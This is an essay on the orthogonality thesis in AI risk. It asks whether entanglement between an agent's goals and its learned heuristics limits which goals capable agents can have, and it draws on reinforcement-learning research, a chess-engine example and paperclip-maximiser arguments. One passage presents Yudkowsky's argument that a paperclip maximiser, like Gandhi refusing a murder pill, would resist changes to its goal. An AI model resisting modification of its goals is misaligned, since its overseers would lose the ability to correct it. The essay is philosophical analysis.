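# Whether the entanglement of goals and learned heuristics weakens the orthogonality thesis or only raises its price

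## The orthogonality thesis and the two readings of entanglement

The orthogonality thesis holds that an agent's intelligence and its goals can vary separately, so a very intelligent agent could have almost any goal, including one that people would find pointless. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the thesis its standard wording in *The Superintelligent Will*, and it has since become a premise in arguments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could be catastrophic. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) describes its role in those arguments: training a system to be very good at finding means to ends does not guarantee that it will care about human welfare or have any aversion to power.

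One reason to doubt the orthogonality thesis is that no real agent works everything out from first principles. It relies on learned shortcuts, some of which serve only the goal it had while learning them. An agent's skills may therefore be harder to separate from its goal than the thesis suggests. People who accept this disagree about whether capable agents with odd goals would just be harder to produce, or so hard to produce that many of them will never exist in practice.

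### Bostrom's wording

An agent pursues a final goal, also called a terminal goal, for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps with something else. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* uses the example of driving to the supermarket for chocolate. The drive is instrumental, since people don't usually make it if they know the chocolate is gone. The same activity can be final for one agent and instrumental for another. In *Orthogonality*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine someone who learns carpentry because they need a table and a neighbour who learns it because they enjoy the work.

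Bostrom's thesis concerns only final goals. He writes that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", then restates this more cautiously, saying that "more or less" any level of intelligence could "in principle" go with "more or less" any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He takes no stand on whether a fully rational or wise agent would reject some goals.

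Both hedges narrow the thesis. "More or less" allows for what Bostrom calls weak constraints. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory for complicated motivations, and a mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also grants that an agent may not count as having a motivation unless that motivation is part of its decision-making, which takes processing power. This concession is close to the worry about shortcuts, but Bostrom treats it as a general requirement for enough processing power and does not consider that particular skills might be tied to particular goals.

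The phrase "in principle" matters more, because Bostrom explains in a footnote that the thesis is about logical possibility. It does not imply that giving a superintelligent agent an arbitrary goal would be practically easy, even for someone who already knew how to build the intelligence. Jessica Taylor, in *the obliqueness thesis*, finds the phrase ambiguous because an agent might exist in the mathematical sense for every pairing of intelligence and goal while some pairings are far more natural and likely than others. Bostrom goes further than his thesis in his conclusion, where he says that a superintelligence that valued only the decimals of pi would be "probably technically easier" to build than one that valued human welfare. He may be right, but this is a claim about difficulty, and the thesis does not support it.

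### The weak and the strong form

Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* separates the claim about existence from the claim about difficulty. Weak orthogonality is the claim that, for any tractable goal, an arbitrarily intelligent agent pursuing it could exist. Strong orthogonality adds that such an agent involves no difficulty beyond working out how to achieve the goal. The agent need not be twisted, inefficient or blind to its own nature.

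His argument uses a thought experiment in which aliens offer a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special intellectual trouble working out what to do. They would estimate how many paperclips each policy would yield and look for one with a high yield, while still meeting needs such as eating. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could run the same calculations. The strong form of the thesis therefore holds that an agent with a given final goal can achieve it at least as well as an agent paid to pursue it could. Yudkowsky and Soares more recently put the claim a little more softly, writing that pursuing a goal for its own sake is "almost never that much harder" than pursuing it instrumentally.

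Tractability here means only how hard it is to find outward actions that achieve the goal. Yudkowsky's example of an intractable goal is to make a certain cryptographic hash of the quantum state of the universe come out as zero as often as possible. Payment would not help, because nobody could work out what to do. If an agent had special trouble continuing to want paperclips, or designing successors that wanted them, he would count that as evidence against the thesis, which he means as an empirical claim, not something true by definition.

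It is less clear whether the difficulty of acquiring skills counts as part of a goal's tractability. Suppose that making paperclips well takes long practice, and that practice at other things helps little. A defender can count this as part of tractability, since the aliens' human employees would have to practise too. A reader of *beliefs are chosen to serve goals*, a 2026 essay against the thesis, gave much the same reply. The essay argues that some goals do not fit into simple models of the world (a worm with 302 neurons cannot want a job), and the reader answered that conceptual complexity can fairly count as part of tractability. This preserves the strong form, but we can then no longer use it to compare the difficulty of making a paperclip agent with that of making an agent that wants something more usual. A sceptical commenter on Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, another posting of Yudkowsky's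 article, complained that supporters defend a version of the thesis that can be true but useless, then rely on one that is useful but implausible.

Anyone who wants to know what agents will actually exist has to compare goals. The capability penalty is how much less an agent with an unusual goal achieves than the best agent built with equal resources for a usual goal. Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano came close to arguing about this quantity in the same comments. Christiano asked whether an "arbitrarily powerful" agent could be a very dumb search with a vast amount of computing power, in which case the thesis would be of little use for forecasting. Yudkowsky proposed counting the thesis as true if a paperclip maximiser could be, say, 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with equivalent resources, and about as advanced technologically. Christiano had assumed a stricter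 standard, under which efficiency approaches 100% as systems grow more sophisticated. With a threshold of 50%, he was willing to call the thesis at least "very likely", though he still thought Yudkowsky's 99% confidence in it was much too high.

### Heuristics and entanglement

The strongest support for weak orthogonality comes from theoretical agents that nobody could build. Yudkowsky points out that researchers can write down formulas for agents that are larger than their environments and use huge amounts of computing power, with any utility function (the score the agent assigns to outcomes). He argues that anyone who denies orthogonality has to claim that the step from these agents to ones with limited computing power works for some goals and fails for others. He thinks there is no known reason to expect that. Learned shortcuts are a candidate reason, because they make that step possible.

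Without heuristics, thinking takes too long. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian argue in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) that choosing an action requires computation, which takes time, so perfectly rational agents do not exist for non-trivial environments. A chess program that always calculated the right move might take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) counts 10<sup>2000</sup> possible 500-word answers that a language model could assemble from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, far too many for any physical computer to score each one. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes an agent in this position as settling for a course of action that looks adequate given its understanding and resources.

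A heuristic is a learned shortcut that saves an agent from working everything out afresh. It might be an estimate of how promising a situation is, or a habit of attending to some things and ignoring others. Heylighen stresses that heuristics tend to depend strongly on the type of problem. A formula in *Toward a normative theory of (self-)management by goal-setting* (2023) makes it possible to see how they might depend on the goal as well. It scores a heuristic *h*, run by a brain *B* in an environment *E* from a starting situation *s*<sub>0</sub>, as follows:

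$$RR(h,E,B)=\mathbb{E}[u(\text{result})\mid s_0,h,E,B]-\mathbb{E}[\text{cost}(t_h,\rho)\mid h,s_0,B,E]$$

The first term is the value to the person of the result that the heuristic can be expected to produce. The second is the expected loss from tying up mental resources *ρ* for the time *t<sub>h</sub>* that the heuristic takes. The best heuristic is the one with the highest expected score among all those the brain can run. Since the score depends on the person's utility *u*, a change in what the person wants can change which heuristic is best, even if the brain, the environment and the loss from thinking stay the same. But one heuristic might score highest under many different utilities, and the formula doesn't determine how often that happens.

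An agent's goal and its learned heuristics are entangled when changing the goal would make some of the heuristics useless or misleading. Suppose a taxi driver switches to delivering parcels after twenty years. She can still use her steering, her knowledge of the city and her sense of which bridge jams at five o'clock. These are goal-general competence, which is skill that helps with most goals in the same environment. But she has also learned to drift towards the station when the late trains come in, to watch the pavement for raised arms, and to dislike empty streets. These habits are goal-specific competence, which helps with one goal or a few similar ones. As a courier, she has no use for the late train times, and her dislike of empty streets misleads her because those are streets where she can park.

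### Building an agent and redirecting one

The driver is a single agent who changes goals mid-career, so the example concerns runtime orthogonality, the ability of one agent to switch between arbitrary goals while it operates. Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's classic statements of the thesis concern design-time orthogonality, the possibility of building a capable agent for any goal. Yudkowsky says the thesis requires only "at least one possible agent" for each goal, and that a particular architecture may suit some goals and not others. He gives the example of AIXI-tl, a theoretical design that can care only about direct functions of its sensory data, such as a reward signal, and does not regard it as a counterexample.

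A machine with runtime orthogonality could have a model of the world, a planner, and a separate component that scores outcomes, so that an engineer could change its goal by swapping the scoring component. Many trained systems aren't divided this way, largely because planning everything afresh takes more computation than relying on habits shaped by one goal. Such a system may do badly when given a new goal.

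That failure need not count against design-time orthogonality. A taxi driver's poor first week as a courier is no evidence that good couriers are impossible, since a firm can train couriers from the start. A failed switch supports a conclusion about design only with a further premise about how capable agents are made. Suppose the only affordable way to make one is to train it first on some common task and adjust its goal afterwards. Then every unusual goal requires a switch, and the difficulty of switching becomes part of the difficulty of designing an agent with that goal. If developers can instead train for the unusual goal from the beginning at a similar price, how hard it is to switch an agent's goal remains a separate question from how hard it is to design an agent with that goal.

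### A price or a limit

The price reading is the view that entanglement makes capable agents with unusual goals harder to produce, but still possible. They might need extra training or computation, or perform somewhat worse, but a realistic developer or training process could still produce them. Arbital's *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals* gives a small example of this attitude. If checking every plan against a demanding final goal took 5% more computation, competent agents could simply do the extra computation.

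The limit reading holds that entanglement shrinks the set of goals that capable agents can in practice come to have or keep. It makes some combinations of goals and capability so difficult to achieve that a realistic developer or training process would not produce or sustain them, although they remain logically possible. A goal could drop out in two ways. Training might never produce a capable agent with that goal, or it might produce one whose goal then drifts or which loses out to rivals without the same burden. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 essay, argues for the second. It fully concedes that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible, but denies that we should expect realistic training, self-modification and competition to end in one.

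The limit reading does not require all capable agents to want the same thing. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticises an earlier defence of orthogonality for arguing only against the view that all superintelligences of human design would share one of a small set of goals, which is a much stronger claim than a critic of orthogonality needs. The limit reading also does not imply that the surviving goals are pleasant. When Christiano imagined orthogonality failing, human values seemed to him much more likely to be ruled out than paperclip maximising.

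A high enough price becomes a limit, so the two readings disagree about something definite only once it is clear who is paying. A cost that a government could easily afford might stop a small company. A developer who wants an agent with a strange goal can set money aside for it, but a training process that isn't aimed at that goal may select against it if it makes the agent even slightly worse at whatever is rewarded. The price reading could therefore be right about goals that somebody chooses but wrong about goals that arise by accident.

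Both readings are compatible with weak orthogonality and with Bostrom's sentence as he qualified it, and neither depends on runtime orthogonality. Someone who holds the price reading can also keep something close to the strong form, along the lines of "almost never that much harder", if the extra difficulty is modest. Someone who holds the limit reading has to reject the strong form as a guide to practice, and will add that the weak form, though true, is a poor basis for predicting which agents anyone will meet.

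Both readings assume that a substantial part of what a capable agent learns is goal-specific, which the convergence reply disputes. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of very different final goals to call for the same intermediate steps, such as gaining knowledge and resources. If Anyone Builds It's *Instrumental Convergence* compares this to drivers, who have many destinations but almost all need to stop for fuel. According to the convergence reply, most learned competence is therefore useful across goals. Entanglement would then add little to the work of giving a capable agent a different goal, and would be no reason to think that some goals are out of reach. But agents that share an intermediate goal might still pursue it with different heuristics. A taxi driver and a courier, for example, both have to read a street at a glance, but they have learned to look for different things.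 The reply therefore also needs to show that agents with different final goals learn similar heuristics.

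## How learned heuristics become tied to one goal

The taxi driver's dislike of empty streets works as a prediction about fares. It has replaced her reasoning that an empty street means few passengers and a poor evening. Skipping those steps makes her reaction quick, but it also makes the reaction hard to correct when she starts carrying parcels instead of passengers.

This can be stated more exactly for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. Treating the reward as the agent's goal is a simplification, since an agent may end up pursuing something other than what its developers rewarded, but it shows which parts of an agent stop working when the goal changes.

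### What a change of reward breaks

Changing the reward does the least damage to an agent whose world model, planner and reward function (the part that scores outcomes) are separate. If the world model predicts that a lever opens a door, that prediction is just as accurate when the agent needs the door shut. The planner has to make a new plan, but the change doesn't invalidate anything the agent has stored.

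Many agents do without the planner. They learn a policy, which maps each situation straight to an action, or a value function, which estimates how much reward the agent can expect from a situation onwards. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define the value of a state *s* under a policy *π* as an expected sum of rewards:

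$$v_\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[R_0+\gamma R_1+\gamma^2 R_2+\cdots\right]$$

Here *R*<sub>0</sub> is the reward for the agent's first action, *R*<sub>1</sub> the reward for its second, and so on, while *γ*, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The expectation averages over all the possible outcomes if the agent starts in *s* and follows *π*. The sum therefore combines knowledge of how the world responds to actions with knowledge of what earns reward into a single number. A value of 7 might come from one large reward far off or several small ones nearby, so when the rewards change, the agent can't tell from the 7 how much of that value still applies. A policy contains even less information, since it may record only which action came out best.

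An engineer can sometimes recover part of the missing knowledge. *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions*, a 2025 paper, derives a model of the environment from value functions an agent has already learned. In a deterministic environment, the value of an action equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Anyone who knows the action's value and the reward can solve for the next state's value, then look for a state that has it. But several states may share that value, and states that differ only in ways the old reward ignored are likely to do so. The method would therefore have most trouble with the distinctions that a new goal might need.

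Agents also lose such distinctions when they learn which situations to treat alike. *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compares two ways of grouping the states of a small grid world, one used to predict values under the best policy for a first task and one used to predict rewards. Agents that reused the value-based grouping on a second task almost always settled on an inferior policy. The reward-based grouping transferred to the second task, and agents that reused it needed less data than an agent that built a full table of that task from scratch.

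World models help in larger environments too. Walker, Vértes and colleagues (2023) found in *Investigating the role of model-based learning in exploration and transfer* that agents with a learned world model adapted to new reward functions better than comparable agents without one, across three simulated domains. The policy the agents learned while exploring also mattered for their success. They had explored out of a built-in drive for novelty or information, so no single task had shaped that policy, and the result doesn't show that a habit learned for one goal survives a change of goal.

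### World models that keep only what the reward needs

Having a separate world model doesn't guarantee that an agent can change goals, because the old reward may have shaped the model as well. Grimm and colleagues recommend shaping the model this way, arguing that an agent has limited capacity and should devote it to the features of the world that its planning will use. They call two models value equivalent, for a given set of policies and set of functions, if both produce the same Bellman updates for all of them. A Bellman update is the step that turns estimates of what the next states are worth into an estimate for the current one. An agent that will only need those updates can use whichever model is simpler without losing anything.

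The simpler model can be wrong about a great deal. For an environment with |*S*| states and |*A*| actions, Grimm and colleagues prove that *m* independent policies and *k* independent functions leave the equivalent models free to vary in at most this many dimensions:

$$|S|\,\bigl(|S||A|-mk\bigr)$$

With ten states and four actions, a model that only has to give correct updates for four policies and five functions can differ from the true model in up to 200 dimensions. With four policies and ten functions, only the true model gives correct updates. If the functions are the value functions of different goals, an agent that has to serve enough goals must learn the true model. An agent with one goal doesn't have to, though it may still learn an accurate model, since the true model is always among the equivalent ones.

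MuZero, which plays Go, chess and shogi at a superhuman level, has a model of this sort. The model learns to predict rewards, values and policies, but isn't required to predict what the system will observe next. In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues trained 30 copies on each of two simple control tasks and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, then compared the models' predicted rewards with the actual rewards. The predictions were less accurate the more the policy being evaluated differed from the policies MuZero had followed while collecting its data. In ordinary play, the learned policy reduced this problem by steering the search towards actions for which the model's predictions were more accurate.

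He and colleagues changed the policy but not the reward, so they didn't test a change of goal. But a new goal will often require actions that the agent has rarely tried, and they found the model weakest on those. The learned policy wouldn't help, since it would keep steering the search towards actions that suited the old goal. And if the new reward depended on something irrelevant to the old one, such as the colour of a spacecraft that the agent had only been trained to land, the model might not represent it at all.

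*Decision-Focused Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Reward Transfer* (2023) does change the reward, by varying the weights that agents give to objectives such as reaching a goal and saving fuel. Models fitted to one weighting did much worse under others, and when saving fuel was given more weight, agents that relied on them failed even to reach the goal. Models fitted only to predict what happens next tended to do better. A robust version of the reward-fitted model did better still, with close to the best possible performance for its type of model, and it did almost as well as the standard version on the original weighting. In this case developers could avoid most of the entanglement with very little loss of performance, as we would expect if entanglement only raises the price of orthogonality. But giving more weight to fuel is a small change of goal, and the robust model might not have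 coped with an objective that was missing from the original mix.

### Millidge's trade-off curve

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that full orthogonality at runtime is inefficient, and therefore a poor default picture of AI systems. An agent with fully separate parts has to plan afresh at every step, which takes an enormous amount of computation. It also has to learn and store facts that are useless for its current goal, in case they become useful for another goal, and it can't specialise in patterns that only one task contains.

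Developers therefore let systems amortise their planning, which means doing it once during training and reusing the result as a policy or value function. Millidge thinks this is a good trade-off for an agent with one job or a few similar ones, although it makes the agent less flexible. He connects it with the no-free-lunch theorems, which show roughly that no method is best across all possible problems. In the extreme case, where a system learns everything from a single reward, he says that whatever was irrelevant to that reward cannot be recovered. The work on inverting value functions suggests that "cannot be recovered" is a little too strong.

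He pictures a trade-off curve with full separation at one end and full specialisation at the other. Humans and large neural networks are somewhere in between, partly modular and partly flexible. One intermediate design, the successor representation, makes the compromise easy to see. It stores *M<sub>π</sub>*(*s*, *s′*), the discounted number of visits that an agent starting in *s* and following its usual policy can expect to make to each state *s′*. When the reward changes, the agent gets new values by a single multiplication:

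$$v_\pi(s)=\sum_{s'}M_\pi(s,s')\,r(s')$$

This takes much less computation than planning again, but the stored visits still describe the route the agent took under its old goal. If the best route has changed, the new values are correct for a policy that the agent should no longer follow. The survey *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) puts such methods between the two extremes because they adapt only partially to a new reward.

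Millidge thinks the future could lead to one fully general system, several, or a very large number of small specialised ones, depending on the slope of the curve over the range of abilities that a near-term general AI might have. He doesn't estimate the slope, but researchers have worked out part of it for simple environments by asking how much more experience an agent needs if it has to be ready for any reward.

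In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) let an agent explore first and told it the reward only afterwards, when it could collect no more data. In an environment with *S* states, an agent that must find a nearly optimal policy for whatever reward it gets needs about *S* times as many episodes as one that knows its reward from the start. They also proved that no algorithm can do much better.

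Preparing for a limited number of goals takes far less experience. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes an algorithm for an agent that will face *N* different rewards. The number of episodes it needs grows only with the logarithm of *N*, so preparing for a million goals takes about twice as much experience as preparing for a thousand. In some environments, an agent can prepare for every goal with almost no extra experience. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studies environments in which both the rewards and the effects of actions depend linearly on a known list of features. Apart from factors that depend on the length of an episode, knowing the reward in advance gives an agent no advantage there in the worst case, because it has to explore everything anyway. The result covers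 only goals that are combinations of the listed features.

These results favour the view that entanglement only makes orthogonality harder to achieve, since even a thousandfold increase in the experience required is finite and the agent needs it only once. But they measure only experience. An agent with perfect data about its environment still has to work out what to do for each new reward, and Millidge attributes much of the difficulty to that step. His argument also has little bearing on design-time orthogonality, since an agent trained for a strange goal from the beginning faces the same trade-off.

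### A chess engine with a new target

In a chess engine, the world model is perfect and only the heuristics depend on the goal. The alignment researcher Mark Xu gave this example (*All of Mark Xu's Comments + Replies*, Alignment Forum) in a discussion of *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, a post that proposes redirecting the search process inside a trained AI. Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, speeds up its search through possible moves with heuristics specialised for winning. Xu asked what would happen if someone retargeted it to maximise the largest number of pawns it ever has.

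Taken literally, the target is trivial, because each side starts with eight pawns and can never gain another, so the engine would meet it before its first move. The example works better if the engine has to keep as many pawns as possible until, say, move sixty. The rules of chess and the procedure for looking ahead stay the same, but the engine can no longer rely on its evaluation of which positions are winning, which would be misleading in some cases. An evaluation built for winning gives a high score to a pawn that is about to reach the far end of the board and become a queen, even though promotion leaves the engine with one fewer pawn.

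Xu's more extreme case is the endgame table, a database that records whether each position with only a few pieces left is a win, draw or loss under perfect play. The retargeted engine would therefore probably have to recompute all of it. The search is easier to reuse. Fairy-Stockfish, a program derived from Stockfish, applies the same search to many regional, historical and modern variants of chess, and its developers report a very high standard of play in almost all of them. But they had to adapt it, and the two readings disagree about how much work that is.

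Xu concluded that the best algorithms for a given objective and a fixed amount of computation basically can't be retargetable in general. He expects heuristics to multiply an agent's speed, so that general methods "just can't compete" with specialised ones. He compares sorting a list by random shuffling with sorting it by quicksort, a standard algorithm that takes far fewer steps. But quicksort is specialised for sorting, and it works for whatever order someone wants. A programmer can make it sort from largest to smallest by reversing one comparison. The example supports his claim that heuristics bring enormous gains, but it doesn't show that those gains depend on the goal. Someone replying in the same discussion made the general point that many heuristics depend on the environment instead.

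Another commenter in the discussion pointed out that a system limited to 10<sup>15</sup> operations can't compare 10<sup>100</sup> plans. It might compare ten or a million, in which case most of its intelligence lies in how it generates those plans. Giving it a new way of scoring plans may achieve little, because its heuristics would still generate plans that suited the old goal. A retargeted Stockfish could choose perfectly among the moves it considered and still miss the quiet move that saves a pawn.

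### Losing a heuristic and learning a replacement

A rough calculation shows how large the loss could be. Suppose an engine has 30 legal moves in every position and looks eight moves ahead, counting both sides. A blind search visits 30<sup>8</sup> lines of play, or about 6.6 × 10<sup>11</sup>. Now suppose a heuristic picks out six moves worth considering in each position, and never discards the best one. The search visits 6<sup>8</sup> lines, about 1.7 million. An engine that loses the heuristic has to do more work by a factor of

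$$\left(\frac{30}{6}\right)^{8}=5^8=390{,}625$$

At a depth of four, the factor is only 5<sup>4</sup>, or 625. Each extra move of look-ahead multiplies it by five, so the agents that plan furthest benefit most from the heuristic. This counts against the hope that entanglement is a weakness of simple systems and will disappear with better planning.

The penalty looks milder if the amount of computation stays fixed. With a budget of 1.7 million lines, the blind engine can look four moves ahead instead of eight, and it loses roughly the same proportion with larger budgets. That handicap could be modest or crippling, depending on how much looking further ahead helps with the task. The penalty also shrinks a great deal if part of the heuristic survives. An engine that can still narrow 30 moves down to ten, using knowledge that serves both goals, visits 100 million lines at depth eight, which is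 about 60 times the original work rather than 390,625 times.

All these factors assume that the engine never replaces the heuristic it lost. Without a replacement, it needs the extra computation at every decision, whereas it may have to learn a new heuristic only once. Suppose that learning one as good as the old takes as much computation as searching 10<sup>15</sup> lines, about 600 million times what the guided engine uses on a move. Compared with blind search at depth eight, the new heuristic would save that much computation after roughly 1,500 decisions, or fewer than forty games of forty moves each. Over enough decisions, the computation used for learning becomes negligible per decision.

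Losing a heuristic therefore favours the limit reading, at least for an agent that has to act on its new goal straight away or can no longer learn. Relearning favours the price reading, since an agent that can relearn once and then perform as well as before has no lasting loss of capability. An endgame table is a good example for the price reading even though a change of goal makes all of it useless, because programmers build such tables by working backwards from finished positions and could repeat the procedure with a different way of scoring the finish.

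An evaluation of unfinished positions is harder to replace, because nobody can be sure beforehand that an equally good one exists for the new goal. Xu notes that its existence requires something like the strategy-stealing assumption, which says roughly that for any strategy that works for an agent with one goal, an agent with a different goal has a comparable one. Even if that holds, he expects finding the new heuristics to take "an entirely parallel learning process". For a developer with the resources to train a second Stockfish, this only makes changing the goal more difficult. Entanglement would limit which goals the agent can pursue competently if no comparable heuristics exist, or if the agent never gets the practice and feedback it would need to find them.

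## The view that entanglement only raises the cost of unusual goals

A developer who can train a second Stockfish does not need to change the first one's target. Commenters made much the same point about Beren Millidge's *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023), the post behind the trade-off curve. They said the orthogonality thesis concerns which agents someone could build, whereas Millidge had described how hard it would be for a single agent to switch goals. Millidge had drawn that distinction in a footnote, but one reader had found the post very confusing until reaching it. Millidge called this a fair point and promised to move the footnote into the main text and find a better name for his subject, perhaps "well factoredness".

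A commenter on the forum LessWrong, replying to *Orthogonality is expensive*, rejected the post's use of the word "orthogonality" but agreed with its substance. The commenter expected that if two superhuman agents had equal computing power but different goals, one might know more about metallurgy and the other more about prime numbers, so their goals would shape even their world models.

This fits the view that entanglement only raises the cost of unusual goals, because neither agent's ignorance need make it less capable. Heuristics for making paperclips might mislead an agent with a more usual goal, but that agent's heuristics would be just as bad for making paperclips. Entanglement alone therefore gives no reason to expect the agent with the unusual goal to be less capable. A critic would also have to argue that good heuristics for that goal are rarer or harder to learn.

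Supporters of the price reading need an argument about cost as well as the claim that an AI with any given goal could exist. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader of *Orthogonality is expensive* took the orthogonality thesis to mean that for any goal there is a possible AI that would try to carry it out. Another replied that this is trivially true, since it requires only that such an AI be physically possible, and that an AI might have to give up part of its initial goal to become more intelligent. The first reader agreed that the claim alone doesn't make all goals equally likely.

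### Aliens who pay for paperclips

Yudkowsky's thought experiment about aliens is relevant to the difficulty of unusual goals because it compares two agents that make paperclips for different reasons. One is a person whom the aliens pay for each paperclip, and the other wants paperclips for their own sake. Both have to work out which policy would produce the most paperclips.

Which policy yields the most paperclips doesn't depend on why anyone wants them. Yudkowsky's article on Arbital connects this with David Hume's observation that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. A paperclip factory's output is a matter of fact, and an agent can predict it without judging whether paperclips are worth having. An agent that simply carries out whichever policy yields the most paperclips needs no other kind of knowledge. Anyone who expects it to do worse than a person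 paid to make them must name a handicap that comes from wanting paperclips for their own sake, for example that such an agent would have to be too unintelligent to notice how pointless they are.

Learned heuristics don't seem to be a handicap of this kind. Entanglement ties heuristics to what an agent is trying to bring about. The paid person and the agent that loves paperclips are both trying to make paperclips, so they need the same shortcuts, such as a feel for when a wire is about to snap. Entanglement is therefore not an objection to the strong form of the thesis as Yudkowsky states it.

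It matters more when we compare paperclips with a more usual goal. The paid person starts with skills she learned over a lifetime of wanting other things, and a new agent would have to acquire those skills. People acquire some of theirs through curiosity, which a paperclip maximiser might lack. Yudkowsky replies that anyone who raises this worry claims to know a better policy for making paperclips than the agent does. An agent that could estimate the benefits of research as well as its critic can would do the research. I find no fault with this reply for a mature agent, but a beginner can't yet estimate those benefits, and being curious may be easier than learning to estimate them.

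A developer can still build in the curiosity, as Walker and colleagues did with their exploring agents, but must then keep it from becoming a rival goal.

A sceptical commenter on the article objected that the alien argument concerns how hard goals are to achieve, not how hard they are to keep. Yudkowsky argues separately that agents would try to keep their goals. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he would expect it to lead to murders, and a paperclip maximiser would likewise refuse to turn into something that made fewer paperclips. The commenter had asked whether Yudkowsky's case would equally support circular preferences, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to milk and milk to tea. Yudkowsky answered that the Gandhi argument and his stronger ones don't, and pointed to formal work on agents that modify themselves. The commenter replied that agents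 might try to preserve their goals and still be unable to become arbitrarily powerful while doing so. Someone might carefully guard their circular preferences, for example, and still be limited by them.

### Trading beliefs for values

Jessica Taylor basically accepts that people could make paperclips for pay, but she replies that the example relies on beliefs and values being interchangeable. Readers would find it awkward to imagine wanting paperclips for their own sake, so Yudkowsky gives them a strange belief about aliens instead. She would rather put the payment in the far future, perhaps in another universe, so that the belief works more like a final goal.

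The interchangeability comes from the formula for expected utility. An agent that is unsure which state *w* the world is in scores an action *a* as follows:

$$EU(a)=\sum_w P(w)\,U(a,w)$$

Here *P*(*w*) is the probability the agent gives to the state, and *U*(*a*, *w*) is how much it values the result of the action in that state. Only their product affects the score, so if we multiply a state's probability by some number and divide every utility in that state by the same number, the score stays the same.

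Suppose two people are deciding whether to make paperclips or keep their day jobs. One is fairly sure the aliens will pay. The other doubts it but cares much more about what happens if they do.

| | Aliens pay | Aliens cheat | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person's probabilities | 0.8 | 0.2 | |
| Utility of making paperclips | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Utility of the day job | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Second person's probabilities | 0.2 | 0.8 | |
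| Utility of making paperclips | 40 | 0 | 8 |
| Utility of the day job | 16 | 1 | 4 |

Both make paperclips, and they would agree about any other option whose utilities differed between them in the same way. Nobody could tell from these choices which of them trusts the aliens. The economist Jacques Drèze explains that, in general, when utilities can depend on the state of the world, choices can show the products of probability and utility but not the separate probabilities and utility scales.

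More information can sometimes separate a person's beliefs from their values. Suppose an inspector gives honest aliens a good report 90% of the time and dishonest aliens a good report 10% of the time. The first person expects a good report with probability 0.74, and the second with probability 0.26. After a good report they would still make the same choice as each other, because both would revise their odds by the same factor. But if reliable records show that 74% of such inspections end in a good report, only the first person's beliefs fit the records. Drèze's example is a sailor who may meet a storm between Bermuda and the Azores. The sailor can take on a crew, which makes losing the mast less likely, and can wait for a forecast whose probabilities the weather office supplies. Together, these two options are enough to separate his beliefs from his values, though neither is enough alone.

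The duality therefore limits what an observer can infer from behaviour, but it doesn't make beliefs and values the same thing. Elliott, in *Realism and representations in decision theory*, similarly argues that two descriptions can imply the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent. Taylor goes further. She thinks that because strong orthogonality is implausible for beliefs, the duality makes it implausible for values too, although she considers this weaker than her argument from the limits of rational agents. The example shows a difficulty with the argument from duality. If someone combined the second person's beliefs with the first person's utilities, making paperclips would score only 2 and the day job would score higher. How well an agent does depends on the fit between its beliefs and its values, so restricting which beliefs can accompany given values needn't restrict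 the values themselves.

Taylor's answer exposes a gap in the alien argument. A more intelligent employee might change her mind about which aliens are honest, or what they would accept as a paperclip, and then make something else. Yudkowsky's example holds those beliefs fixed. It shows that planning for paperclips isn't especially hard, but not that an agent would keep that goal after becoming much more intelligent. Taylor thinks intelligence tends to change values without making them all converge.

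None of this makes learned heuristics harder to use. In the table, both people give the two actions scores of 8 and 4, so an agent that learned those scores from experience could use them under either description.

### Adding a target to the end of a chain

Some critics of orthogonality argue that an agent that wants resources for their own sake will always be much better at getting them than one that wants them for making paperclips, so competition would leave only the first kind. Yudkowsky answers this in another Arbital article, *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals*, by describing what the paperclip maximiser would have to think about.

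The agent's final goal, *U*<sub>0</sub>, is the number of paperclips in the universe. To achieve it, the agent adopts a chain of subgoals, starting with getting control of matter (*W*<sub>1</sub>), exploring the universe to find some (*W*<sub>2</sub>) and building interstellar probes (*W*<sub>3</sub>). Further down the chain, it has to lay rails for a cart of titanium (*W*<sub>20</sub>) and move a controller upwards (*W*<sub>25</sub>). Each step has to leave the earlier ones achievable. For example, matter that the agent controls but can never turn into paperclips is no use to it.

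An agent that only wants to hoard matter can drop *U*<sub>0</sub>, but it still has to explore, build probes and lay rails without letting one step ruin another. Most of the work goes into problems like designing a probe, which are the same for a paperclip maximiser. On the pessimistic assumption that each agent checks every pair of targets for conflicts, the hoarder's 25 targets make 300 pairs and the paperclip maximiser's 26 make 325, about 8% more. Yudkowsky expects a good planner to need far fewer checks, since an agent laying rails can mostly forget what the titanium is for. It has to look further ahead only when a choice could have large distant effects, such as handing the job to a superintelligence whose only goal is to build more railway.

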